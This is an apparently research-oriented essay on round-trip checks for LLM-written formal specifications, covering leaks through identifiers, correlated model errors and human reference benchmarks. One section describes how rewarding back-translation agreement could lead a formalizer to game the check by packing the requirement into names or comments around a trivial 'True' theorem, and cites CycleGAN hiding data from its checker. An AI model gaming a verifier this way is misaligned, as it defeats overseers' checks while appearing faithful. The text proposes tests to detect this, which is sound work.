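### Leaks in published round trips

Showing the back-translator the requirement is the most direct leak. Amster and colleagues did this deliberately to find out how much the blind design contributes. Across the four formal languages, claimcheck's rejection rate for faulty statements fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, while its acceptance rate for faithful statements stayed the same or rose. One would expect both changes if the back-translator had started to echo the requirement.

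The average of the two rates fell by only 0.8 to 3.0 points, which understates the effect of the leak. On Dafny, claimcheck normally accepts 5.5% of faulty contracts, and a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 17. If the back-translator sees the requirement, the published averages imply that claimcheck accepts 11.5% to 14.3% of faulty contracts, and the ratio falls to between 6.6 and 8.

Other leaks are accidental. In the data behind claimcheck, each row has an identifier that records how the team made the row. For example, `abs__C1` marks a pair from Clover's class C1, and another identifier ends in `control__true_and`. An early version of the test program passed these identifiers to the back-translator and the judge as the name of the formal statement, but not to the direct judge used as the baseline.

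It isn't clear which way this leak pushed the scores. A judge that trusted the word "control" would accept rows it should accept, but Amster and colleagues think the tag "semantic" could have had the opposite effect. They concluded that nobody could interpret the early scores, removed the tags and reran everything.

The back-translator in the audit by Meek and colleagues had no access to the textbook, but it received more than the logic of each statement. Its prompt included the entry's kind, a name from the project's records and the Lean statement. The records may hold textbook labels, Lean identifiers or both, but a Lean declaration normally begins with its identifier anyway. One theorem in the audit is named `globalError_recurrence_bound_textbook`, which describes the result and implies that it matches the textbook.

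Meek and colleagues instructed the back-translator not to add or drop hypotheses, and the round trip still marked 40% of the statements in their own project as different from the textbook. The names therefore didn't hide every error, but they could have hidden some. Rerunning the audit with neutral names would show how many verdicts depended on the names.

In the Texas study, Amrollahi and colleagues used models to formalize each rule with a fixed list of predicates. The back-translations tended to repeat the predicate names word for word, which made them wordier than the statute. The entailment model that compared the two texts often treated the extra words as extra conditions and labelled the back-translation "strengthened", even when the formalization was faithful.

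This label was more common among rules that passed the solver's check (21.7%) than among those that failed (15.5%). Amrollahi and colleagues therefore left it out of their measure of drift. The copied words came from the predicate list and not from the statute, so they made faithful translations look less faithful, whereas copying usually makes two texts look more alike.

Copying also makes it easier for a wrong formalization to pass the formal comparison. If the formalizer wrongly picks the predicate `in_captivity` for a rule about legally protected animals, the back-translator writes "the animal is in captivity", and the re-formalizer finds the same predicate on its list. An accurate paraphrase might also have led to that predicate, but a verbatim copy makes the match almost certain.

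### Earlier cases in translation and image generation

People have long checked translations between human languages by translating the result back and comparing it with the original. Harold Somers tested this method in *Round-Trip Translation: What Is It Good For?* (2005) and found that the quality of the returned text was a poor guide to the quality of the translation.

Copying was part of the reason. The statistical translation systems of the time often left a word unchanged if they didn't recognize it. Suppose a system translates an English sentence about a notary into German but leaves "countersigned" in English. On the way back, the word again passes through unchanged and ends up in its original place. The comparison counts it as a perfect match, although it was never translated into German.

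In *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation* (2023), Zhuo, Xu and colleagues blamed this copying for the bad reputation of round-trip translation as an evaluation method. When they prevented the systems from copying, round-trip scores became a much better indicator of translation quality. An identifier in a contract has the same effect as an untranslated word, because it carries English through the formal text and back out.

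Comparing meanings instead of exact words doesn't help with copying, because a copied phrase has the same meaning as the original as well as the same words. It does help when an accurate back-translation uses different words from the original. Moon, Cho and Park showed in *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (2020) that round-trip scores agreed better with human ratings when a language model measured the similarity of the sentences.

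A system can also learn to hide information in the intermediate step of a round trip. CycleGAN is a method for training two neural networks to convert images from one kind to another and back, for example from aerial photographs to street maps, and it rewards them for recovering the original photograph. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017), Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler found that the recovered photographs contained details that were not visible in the maps. The network that drew the maps had encoded these details as a faint pattern that people could hardly see but the other network could decode.

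### What a reward for agreement would encourage

A formalizer has an easier way to pass information along, because formal languages allow comments and descriptive names. Some developers now reward a formalizer in training when the back-translation resembles the original problem, as in the cycle-consistency fine-tuning described earlier. Take this constructed Lean output for the running example:

`-- s is the sum of the integers from 1 to n`
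`theorem sum_of_integers_from_1_to_n : True`

The theorem states only that `True` is true, which is trivial to prove and has nothing to do with sums. If the back-translator repeated the comment, the formalizer would still get a nearly perfect reward. If the training program removed comments but kept names, the theorem's name would be almost as useful to the back-translator.

Training is unlikely to begin with such an extreme case. More plausibly, names would gradually become longer and more comments would repeat the problem. Each addition could raise the reward a little, and would also weaken the incentive to fix the formula, because a correction adds little to the similarity score once the back-translator can recover the original wording from the names.

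Researchers could test for this by taking the formalizer's outputs from before and after training, stripping the comments, replacing the names with neutral ones, and having the same back-translator describe them again. If removing the English lowers the score much more after training than before, the formalizer has learned to put the answer in the names. Experts could also grade a sample of the formulas, since a rise in reward without a rise in faithfulness would point to the same problem.

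Amrollahi and colleagues took a similar precaution without training a model. They kept the entailment score out of their repair loop and used it only afterwards, so that the repairs would not optimize a noisy measure. But the loop stops as soon as the two formalizations agree, which slightly favors back-translations that make the original predicates easy to recover.

### Removing names and comments

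The simplest remedy is to remove the English from the formal text before back-translation. A script can delete comments and docstrings and replace each chosen name with its own placeholder throughout. These changes don't affect what a contract requires. Parameters and Lean hypotheses need new names too, since a hypothesis called `h_pos` suggests that something is positive, regardless of its formula.

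Sun and colleagues hide the method's name in part of Clover. When GPT-4 rebuilds a program from its contract, the method appears as `foo`, so the model can't just write the program that the name suggests. For `maxArray`, it sees only that `foo` takes an array and returns a number, followed by the conditions on that number. When GPT-4 writes a new contract from the English description, Clover keeps the name `maxArray`. This is harmless if the description is complete, but a model could use the name to supply a condition that the description lacks.

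Claimcheck removes some of the English when it extracts its data. In the files for the Lean, Isabelle and Rocq problems, the English problem is directly above the theorem. The extraction separates the two, so the back-translator doesn't receive the requirement as a comment. A model could also infer the intended behavior of a Dafny method from its body without reading the contract, so the team removes the method bodies but leaves the method names.

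Placeholders should be meaningless names, such as `f1` and `x2`, which give the model neither the original hint nor a false one. Wang and colleagues also tried shuffling the existing names, so that a sorting function might be called `aes_encryption`. On average, this did slightly more harm than using random strings, presumably because a wrong word misleads the model, while a random string only removes information.

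Telling the back-translator to ignore the names would be easier than adding a renaming script, but the 12 runs by Guzmán Lorenzo suggest that the instruction might not work. His experiment used a different task and scrambled code, so the result may not carry over to contracts. Renaming avoids this uncertainty, because a back-translator can't copy a name it hasn't seen.

However, renaming can lead the judge to reject faithful statements if the back-translator describes them badly without the original names. Le and colleagues' results suggest that this risk depends on the kind of program. It should be small for a contract for a function that returns the largest element of an array, which resembles the contest programs, and larger for a specification of a whole game or payroll system.

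One way to limit this drawback is to run the back-translator twice, once with the original names and once with placeholders. If both descriptions match the requirement, the names probably made no difference. If only the description with the original names matches, a person should look at the contract. For `remove_front`, a back-translator that relied on the name would write "without its front element" with the original names and "without its last element" with placeholders, and the disagreement would expose the fault.

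### Replacing names with definitions

A placeholder hides the name of a helper predicate, but the back-translator still needs to know what the predicate means. Consider this constructed Dafny predicate:

`predicate Sorted(b: seq<int>) { |b| < 2 || b[0] <= b[1] }`

A predicate named `Sorted` might compare only the first two elements of a sequence, so that it is true of [1, 2, 0]. The clause `ensures Sorted(b)` looks right in a contract, and a back-translator that sees only the clause is likely to write "*b* is in order". *Unfolding* the definition, which means replacing the name with its body, turns the clause into `ensures |b| < 2 || b[0] <= b[1]` and makes the error visible.

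Claimcheck's data needed a simple form of unfolding. Its competition problems store the answer in a separate constant, so a theorem may state only that some quantity equals a named constant. Amster and colleagues put the actual answer back into the text accompanying each theorem, because a statement about an unknown constant would seem to have no content.

Unfolding also helps with the running example, but renaming would not. `Finset.range` is a library name, not one the formalizer chose, and the back-translator misinterprets it. If the back-translator's prompt includes the rule that i belongs to `Finset.range n` exactly when i < n, the back-translator can describe the formula as the sum of the natural numbers below n. The judge can then see that the last term is missing.

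Unfolding every definition would make most statements unreadable. Mathlib, for example, builds the real numbers out of sequences of fractions, which a back-translator doesn't need to describe an inequality. A practical rule is to unfold whatever the formalizer defined for the task and to explain library functions with short, proven facts like the one about `range`. Mistakes are more likely in the formalizer's own definitions than in a library with thousands of users.

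### Predicates that have no definition

Some names have nothing behind them to unfold. The vocabulary that Amrollahi and colleagues use for wildlife law contains the line

`(declare-fun protected_by_code (Animal) Bool)`

This declares a predicate that is either true or false of any animal. The solver has no other information about it. The predicate stands for a long list of protected species that the team chose not to spell out, so the reader can learn its meaning only from its name.

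Replacing names with placeholders removes the leak, but it also removes the content that the check is supposed to compare. For example, with the original names, the formalization of a rule that nobody may hunt a protected animal amounts to "if `protected_by_code` holds of an animal, then no person `hunts` it". With placeholders, it becomes "if `p1` holds of a thing, then `p2` holds between no person and that thing". Even the best possible back-translator could not recover the statute from this, so the judge would have to reject every formalization, right or wrong.

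This objection applies to most of the statutory vocabulary, which has close to 200 predicates, and to any specification that refers to things outside mathematics. For example, the specification of a medical device may include a predicate for "the patient is allergic" that no formula defines. Program contracts about numbers and arrays are less affected, because their conditions eventually reduce to operations that Dafny defines.

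A formalizer that invents a predicate while reading a rule can put the whole rule into the predicate's name. A predicate such as `must_yield_within_30_feet_unless_signalled` would give a perfect back-translation even if the formula around it contained no logic. Amrollahi and colleagues avoid this by fixing the vocabulary before formalization starts. They drafted the vocabulary by hand, had a language model extend it, and then removed or rewrote predicates that broke their design rules.

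Those rules limit how much information a name can contain. Each predicate should express a single concept that many rules can use, and numerical limits should appear as numbers in the formula instead of as words in a name. A formalizer expressing "within 30 feet" then has to write a comparison with 30, which the solver can check and the back-translator must read. The back-translator can still copy the name `protected_by_code`, but it cannot get the surrounding conditions, exceptions and numbers from that name.

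For statutes, it therefore makes sense to keep the names in the fixed vocabulary and replace only those that the formalizer invents. A lawyer could write a short definition to accompany each predicate, so that the back-translator doesn't have to infer what `protected_by_code` covers from its name. Somebody still has to compare the species listed in that definition with the statute to check that they are the right ones.

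## Whether a different model family helps

Replacing the names in a formal statement keeps the back-translator from copying them, but the back-translator can still misread the notation the same way as the formalizer. Another remedy is to use models from different families. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share training data, a base model or a training method. How much this helps depends on which step gets the new model and how often the two families make the same mistakes.

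### Which step gets the new model

If the formalizer misreads `range n` as running from 1 to n, a back-translator from another family may read it correctly, which lets the judge reject the formula. So using a back-translator from a different family can lower *h*, the share of unfaithful statements whose errors stay hidden.

A judge from a different model family can catch misreadings of the requirement, though it can't lower *h*. In the earlier example about a tenant's notice, it might correctly read the 30-day deadline that a judge from the formalizer's family might misread in the same way as the formalizer.

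In a formal comparison, a developer can also replace the re-formalizer. This can help when the back-translator has misread `range n` as including `n`, because a re-formalizer that knows the convention would write `range (n + 1)` and the solver would find a difference. It doesn't help catch a wrong formula that the back-translator describes accurately.

A new re-formalizer would also reject a correct formula if the back-translator had misread it. The new re-formalizer is more useful when a judge also compares the two English texts.

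| Step with a new model | Errors it could expose | Errors it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translator | misread notation, clauses added to the English | misreadings of the requirement that the judge shares |
| Judge | misreadings of the requirement | anything the back-translation hides |
| Re-formalizer | misread notation that would otherwise cancel out, ambiguous back-translations | wrong formulas with accurate descriptions |

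A developer can also skip the back-translation, have models from two families formalize the requirement separately, and compare the results with a solver. According to Amrollahi and colleagues, Li and colleagues use a related method for mathematics, generating several formalizations and choosing among them partly by how well they agree.

### Why separate authors fail together

Software engineers studied a similar arrangement in the 1980s. In *N-version programming*, several people separately write the same program from one specification. The versions run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. Engineers expected a large gain in reliability because they assumed programs written independently would fail independently.

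Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this assumption is usually false, even if the programmers never communicate. They imagine a population of programmers who could each write the program. For an input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the proportion of their programs that fail on it. An input is difficult if its θ is high.

If two programs come from this population at random, the probability that both fail on a particular input is θ(*x*)². The probability that both fail on a random input is the average of θ², which is

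P(both fail) = q² + Var(θ)

Here q, the average of θ, is the failure rate of a typical program, and Var(θ) is the variance of θ across inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together at a rate of q². The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs that can occur are equally difficult. Otherwise, two independently written programs fail together at a rate higher than q².

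The same calculation applies to two models that formalize the same requirements. Suppose that 80% of the requirements are easy, with an error rate of 5%, and 20% are hard, with an error rate of 80%. Each model is then wrong on 20% of the requirements. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4%. But the formula gives

0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.13

so both are wrong on 13%. When one model makes an error, the other is also wrong 65% of the time.

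Adding more models and taking a majority vote helps little. With three models, the majority is wrong on 18.5% of the requirements, compared with 20% for a single model. If the models' errors were independent, a three-model vote would be wrong on only 10.4%. The vote removes nearly all the errors on easy requirements, but it raises the error rate on hard ones from 80% to about 90% because most of the models get those wrong. With five models, the overall error rate rises to 18.9%.

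### Models with different hard items

Eckhardt and Lee's formula assumes that both programs come from the same population, so that the same inputs are hard for both. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the model to deliberate diversity, where the developers use different methods or tools. Each method A and B then has its own difficulty function, and

P(both fail) = q_A × q_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

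The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It can be negative if the inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other, and then the two programs fail together less often than independent programs would.

The same holds for a formalizer and a back-translator. In the table, each model is wrong on 20% of the items, as in the example, and only the number of hard items they share varies. An item is a requirement together with the notation it needs.

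| Relationship between the two models | Both wrong | Back-translator wrong when the formalizer is |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, with fixed mistakes | 20% | 100% |
| Different models, same hard items | 13% | 65% |
| Different models, half the hard items shared | 7.4% | 37% |
| Different models, unrelated hard items | 4% | 20% |
| Different models, no hard items shared | 1.8% | 9% |

Switching to another model lowers the joint error rate from 20% to 13% even if the hard items stay the same. Lowering it further requires a model for which different items are hard, and choosing one from a different developer doesn't guarantee that.

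These percentages also include cases where the two models make different mistakes, which Eckhardt and Lee count because the voting system fails in those cases too. In a text comparison, however, the back-translator hides an error only if its mistake turns the wrong formula back into the requirement. The last column is therefore an upper limit on *h*, at least for errors that stay hidden because the back-translator misread the formula.

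### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the independence assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests.

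Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random test cases and compared the results with a thoroughly tested reference program's. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But the number of tests on which several programs failed was "substantially more than expected", and on some tests eight failed together.

This would be very unlikely if the failures were independent. Even if every program had failed on 1% of the tests, which is more than any of them did, a rough calculation gives an expected 0.0002 or so tests in a million with eight failures.

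The students named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the most difficult. A faulty specification is unlikely to be the main cause of their shared mistakes, because Knight and Leveson had rewritten it after an earlier experiment revealed ambiguities. A user's requirement rarely gets that much attention before a model formalizes it, so ambiguity could be an additional cause there.

Knight and Leveson also criticized a testing method that closely resembles a round trip. Some engineers proposed running two versions of a program on many inputs and treating the output as correct whenever the versions agreed. Two earlier experiments had done this without otherwise checking the agreed outputs, so an error that both versions made would have gone unnoticed. Another experiment used specifications in three different languages, but one person had written all three, so Knight and Leveson called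 the specifications' independence "syntactic only".

### How often current models share mistakes

Researchers have now run large studies of the mistakes language models share, mostly on multiple-choice questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the published answers of 71 models on the Helm leaderboard and 349 on a HuggingFace leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

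On Helm, where each question has three wrong answers, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On HuggingFace, where most questions have nine wrong answers, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Some pairs agreed much more often. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

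A shared developer explains only a little of this agreement. In a regression on the Helm data, models from the same developer agreed on their errors 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy had a larger effect. The regression predicts that two models from different developers, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, agree on 74% of shared errors. On HuggingFace the effects were more even, with 7 points for a shared developer, 8 for a shared base architecture and 5 for high accuracy in both models.

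The earlier table has no value for how often two mistakes match, and the 60% figure can stand in for it. If two models have the same hard items and 60% of their joint mistakes match, the back-translator hides 39% of the formalizer's errors. Passing the check can then multiply the odds that the formalization is faithful by at most 2.6. If their hard items are unrelated, the back-translator hides 12% of the errors and the limit rises to 8.3. It is unclear whether 60% is realistic for formal statements.

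*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found the same pattern among 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Every pair chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. But model family did not reliably predict which models made different errors. Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct made very different errors from all the others, while its close relatives, the base version and the 3.1 release, did not stand out.

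Bradley also looked at seven questions on which at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same answer and the answer key marked it wrong. In six of them, the official answer was wrong or more than one answer was correct. Such errors in the key slightly inflate the measured correlation. For a round trip, this suggests that when models from several families agree on a reading that differs from the author's, the author should recheck the requirement before assuming the models are wrong.

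Another alarming-looking result is weaker evidence than it seems. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and Spiro concludes that the three models work like a single oracle with some noise.

Spiro defines a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Since every model's error includes the same outcome, the errors are correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated. Two programs that gave random probabilities between 0 and 1, on events that happened half the time, would have errors correlated at 0.75. All three models also overestimated how often the events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared mistake.

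### Judges and similar models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, because two accurate models will agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. In its simplest form, their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. κ is 0 when the models agree no more than that, and 1 when they always agree. If two models each get 20% of four-option questions wrong, both get 13% wrong, and they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, κ is 0.45. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option.

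They then had nine models judge free-form answers from other models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for the accuracy of the model being judged (partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65). For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a large Llama model correct 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

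This happens because, as Kim and colleagues observed, a judge that has to rely on its own knowledge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer itself. A judge that compares two English texts has an easier task, since it doesn't need to know the answer. But it still has to interpret the requirement, and similarity to the formalizer could bias that interpretation.

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Littlewood and a colleague studied a comparable trade-off for ordinary software, where testing and debugging make each version more reliable but can also make the versions less diverse.

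A weaker back-translator from another model family can hide more of a formalizer's errors than a stronger one from the same family, even if its mistakes are unrelated to the formalizer's. Suppose a formalizer is wrong on 20% of items. A strong back-translator from the same family is wrong on 5% of items, all of which the formalizer also gets wrong, so it can hide at most a quarter of the formalizer's errors. A weaker one from another family is wrong on 30% of items, independently of the formalizer. It can hide up to 30% of the formalizer's errors, and it also misdescribes 30% of the faithful statements.

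### From exam questions to formal statements

Formalization differs from these tests in several ways, some of which may make a different model family more helpful and others less. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, so two models will sometimes pick the same one by chance. A statute with nested exceptions can be formalized incorrectly in many more ways, and two unrelated mistakes would rarely cancel out.

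For the conventions of a formal language, though, there is often just one likely mistake. A model that fails to apply Lean's rule for subtracting natural numbers will almost certainly use ordinary subtraction instead. Two families that both miss the rule would then make the same mistake, so their mistakes could match more often than the 60% on Helm. The families also share much of their training material on Lean, since Mathlib is public and is by far Lean's most important library.

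The studies also gave every model the same task, whereas formalizing and back-translating are different tasks. A requirement can be hard to formalize even if the resulting formula is easy to read. If a formalizer drops a complicated exception from a statute, any competent back-translator, including the same model in a fresh session, will correctly describe the simpler rule. Changing the model family would make little difference for errors of this kind because there was no shared blind spot to remove.

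A different model family should therefore help most with misread notation, provided the new model knows the convention. A developer can test this by asking candidate back-translators to describe short formulas with known traps, such as `range n`, natural-number subtraction and division by zero. The results are a better basis for choosing a model than general similarity scores, which depend as much on questions about history, law or chemistry as on questions about Lean.

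### Three families in one audit

Only a few published round trips have mixed model families. In one, Meek and colleagues audited a project called OpenMath, in which Claude Opus 4.6 had formalized part of a numerical analysis textbook. DeepSeek V4 Pro translated the Lean statements back, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, compared the results with the textbook. Meek and colleagues say they chose a different family for the judge "to avoid correlated blind spots".

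That reason concerns the judge and the back-translator, but the difference between Claude, which wrote the statements, and DeepSeek, which read them, is more useful.

Meek and colleagues also ran a direct judge on the same statements, and on the output of two other systems, M2F and RepoProver. The direct judge and the round trip gave the same verdict on 73% to 78% of the statements. Meek and colleagues take this as a sign that the error rates they found are not just a product of one judge. But two checks that both accept most statements will often agree by chance. The published counts allow a rough correction, using the same formula as for κ:

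| Project | Accepted by direct judge | Accepted by round trip | Agreement | Expected by chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath | 58% | 60% | 72.6% | 52% | 0.43 |
| M2F | 75% | 74% | 74.7% | 62% | 0.33 |
| RepoProver | 82% | 81% | 78.4% | 70% | 0.28 |

RepoProver has the highest raw agreement but the lowest agreement beyond chance. The M2F figures are also hard to interpret because, for 1,834 of its 1,864 statements, the English "original" was a description M2F itself had generated. The audit therefore mostly tested whether M2F was consistent with itself.

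The two checks also share a model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was both the direct judge and the back-translator. If it misunderstands a Mathlib convention, it can wrongly accept a statement when judging directly and hide the same error when back-translating, so the two checks would agree because of a shared mistake.

For OpenMath, the published totals determine how the verdicts on its 95 statements overlap:

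| | Round trip accepts | Round trip rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Direct judge accepts | 43 | 12 |
| Direct judge rejects | 14 | 26 |

If the direct judge were always right, the round trip would accept 78% of the faithful statements and 35% of the unfaithful ones, a likelihood ratio of 2.2. In the expert check of 20 verdicts, both disputed verdicts were among the ten rejections. If a fifth of the judge's 40 rejections were mistaken, the ratio would be between 1.6 and 4.3, depending on how many of the wrongly rejected statements the round trip accepted.

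Most of that range is above the ratios of 1.1 to 1.5 from the earlier studies of model-made errors, but it is too early to credit the mix of families. The material, prompts and models were different, and nobody ran the audit with Claude as its own back-translator. The experts checked only the direct judge, so there is no human count of the errors that DeepSeek's back-translations hid.

### The same model in both roles

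Amster and colleagues offer a closer comparison because they changed one model at a time. Their runs used the version of claimcheck whose judge also receives the formal statement, and the scores are the same averages as before.

| Back-translator | Judge | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 95.2 | 96.1 | 92.8 | 95.3 |
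| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.0 | 85.9 | 82.8 | 87.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.2 | 83.8 | 77.9 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.7 | 95.0 | 91.7 | 95.3 |

Using Gemini for both steps instead of pairing it with Claude lowered the scores by 0 to 1.1 points, which is within the margin of error. The ranking of the judges didn't depend on model family either, since the pair of Claude models came second in every language, behind one mixed pair and ahead of two others. The quality of the judge evidently mattered much more than whether it came from the same family as the back-translator.

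Because the errors were planted, this result provides little evidence about blind spots shared by the formalizer and back-translator. A judge that can see the formal statement may notice an error that the back-translation hides, which would reduce the effect of changing the back-translator. Amster and colleagues did not try Gemini in both roles with a judge that sees only the English.

### Claude diagnosing GPT's formalizations

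In the Texas study, Amrollahi and colleagues mixed Claude and GPT only in the step that diagnoses failed comparisons. When GPT diagnosed its own failures, it attributed 83% of those for the traffic rules and 97% of those for the wildlife rules to the original formalization.

Claude then took over the diagnosis, while GPT continued to do the translations and repairs. The number of rules that passed rose from 124 to 136 out of 150 for traffic, and from 60 to 72 out of 76 for wildlife. Random variation is unlikely to explain these increases, since two repeat runs with GPT alone gave 122 and 126 for traffic, and 61 and 60 for wildlife.

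However, much of GPT's bias came from an instruction in the prompt to examine the original formalization first and stop at the first fault. When Amrollahi and colleagues prompted it to consider all the steps together, it located the fault in the original formalization in only 9% of the traffic cases and 16% of the wildlife cases. They did not repeat the repairs with the new prompt, so GPT might have matched Claude's results without a change of model family.

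The pass rate can also rise without the formalizations getting better. With Claude as the diagnostician, slightly more than half of the diagnoses blamed one of the later steps, and repairing those steps leaves the original formalization unchanged.

The only evidence on whether the additional passes were faithful comes from the entailment model. With GPT's own diagnosis, 184 rules passed, and the entailment model marked 29 of them as contradictory or unrelated to the original. With Claude's diagnosis, 208 passed and 31 were marked. So 24 more rules passed and only two more were marked, which is mildly reassuring. But the labels are noisy, and the human check did not cover any of the GPT runs.

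### An experiment that would measure the benefit

No published study seems to have paired each of several formalizers with each of several back-translators and counted the errors that the back-translations fail to show. In such a study, three models from different families could formalize the same requirements, and experts could pick out the unfaithful results. Each model would then translate all the unfaithful statements back without seeing the requirements or any informative names, and an expert would decide whether each back-translation shows the error.

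The researchers should compare how often each back-translator hides its own errors with how often it hides the other model's. If Claude hides 40% of its own errors and 25% of GPT's, while GPT hides 40% of its own and 25% of Claude's, changing families helps. If Claude hides 25% of both models' errors and GPT hides 40% of both, Claude is simply the better back-translator, and a developer should use it even to check Claude's own formalizations.

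A smaller effect takes more statements to detect. About 50 unfaithful statements in each group would usually be enough to detect a fall in the share of hidden errors from 65% to 37%, the difference in the earlier table between sharing all hard items and sharing half of them. Detecting a fall from 45% to 40% would take about 1,500 in each group.

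## Human-written references and rule-based back-translation

Models from different families can still share mistakes, because they learned from much of the same Lean code. A developer can reduce this dependence by giving part of the check to a person, or to a program that translates by fixed rules. A person can contribute at four points:

| What a person supplies | Shared error it removes | Errors that remain |
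|---|---|---|
| The original requirement | a model's misreading of its source, repeated on both sides of the comparison | notation that both translators misread |
| A reference formalization | notation that both translators misread, since nobody needs a back-translation | mistakes in the reference |
| A reference back-translation | notation that the formalizer and a model back-translator would both misread | the writer's own slips, and conventions that the English leaves out |
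| A reading of the model's back-translation | misreadings of the requirement that the formalizer and a model judge share | everything the back-translation hides |

In the running example, suppose the formalizer wrongly writes `Finset.range n` and the back-translator describes it as the sum from 1 to n. Comparing the back-translation with a human-written requirement doesn't expose the error, because the two match. A person who reads only the back-translation will approve it for the same reason. A reference formalization with `Finset.range (n + 1)` would expose the error, and so would a Lean expert's own description of the formula as the sum from 0 to n − 1.

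An expert who can write a reference back-translation of a formula could also compare the formula with the requirement directly, and would have to write a new reference for every new formula. Reference back-translations are therefore more useful for testing a back-translator. An expert describes a fixed set of tricky formulas once, and developers compare each candidate model's descriptions with the expert's.

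### Why the requirement has to come from a person

The audit by Meek and colleagues included M2F, a system that had turned hundreds of pages of mathematics into Lean. Its published output contained only Lean code, so the auditors had no textbook statements to compare it with. They used the comment above each theorem instead, but M2F had written nearly all of those comments. The audit tested whether the Lean text matched an independent source for only 30 entries.

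For example, a textbook might state that a continuous function on a closed interval has both a maximum and a minimum. Suppose a system formalizes only the maximum and comments "a continuous function on a closed interval has a maximum". An accurate back-translation matches the comment, so even a perfect judge accepts the theorem, although both the comment and the back-translation omit the minimum.

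Such a comparison can still find errors. The direct judge marked 25% of M2F's entries as different from their English text, so either the judge was wrong or M2F's comments often didn't match its own theorems. But the figure doesn't show how often M2F departed from the textbook. OpenMath's figure was higher, at 42%, and Meek and colleagues tentatively attribute the gap to Mathlib's better coverage of M2F's subject. The fact that M2F wrote its own comments could also explain part of the gap.

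A developer can create the same problem by asking a model to clarify a vague request and then checking the formalization against the clarified version. If the model misunderstood the request, the clarified version contains the misunderstanding too. The developer should compare the clarified version with what they wanted before using it as the requirement, or keep the original wording in the check.

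### Comparing with a hidden reference

Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, built a benchmark of 161 small programming problems in Lean. A person wrote a reference specification for each one. The part that tests formalization has three steps:

1. The model reads the English description and writes a Lean specification without seeing the reference.
2. The model receives the reference and tries to prove that the two specifications are equivalent.
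3. Lean checks the proof.

In the running example, the reference is `s = ∑ i ∈ Finset.range (n + 1), i`. A model that wrote `Finset.range n` cannot prove the two equivalent, because for n = 4 its version requires s to be 6 and the reference requires 10. The specification `2 * s = n * (n + 1)` is correct even though it looks quite different from the reference, but the model has to prove the formula for the sum before Lean will accept the equivalence.

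A second Lean benchmark, Verina (2025), uses a looser test. According to *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026), it first uses a model-based prover to check whether the generated specification is sound and complete. The prover rarely gives a definite result, and when it doesn't, Verina relies on test cases.

Writing a reference for CLEVER took 25 minutes on average, and a colleague's review took another 15. At that rate, the whole benchmark took more than 100 hours. A developer who has a trusted reference for a new requirement has little reason to formalize it again, so this method is mostly useful for measuring formalizers. Running a round-trip check on the formalizations that were compared with references would also show how often the check accepts wrong ones.

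### When an equivalence proof shows too little

A proof that two theorem statements imply each other doesn't always show that they have the same meaning. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026), in *SemantEq*, give the example of "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational". Both are theorems in Mathlib, so a prover can show that the first implies the second by proving the second without using the first, and likewise in the other direction. A stronger prover can "match" more unrelated theorems in this way.

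The running example doesn't have this problem, because its formula is true for some values of s and false for others. Program specifications can have the opposite problem, which is that no program can meet them. CLEVER's equivalence theorem states that the same programs meet both specifications. If no program can meet either, the theorem is true however much the two specifications differ. Sosso and colleagues found two equivalence proofs of this kind.

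They suggest requiring equivalence separately for each input, or a working program that meets each specification. Amster and colleagues guarded against a similar problem when they built claimcheck's benchmark. They kept a rewritten Dafny contract only if Dafny proved it equivalent to the original and could not prove the postcondition false.

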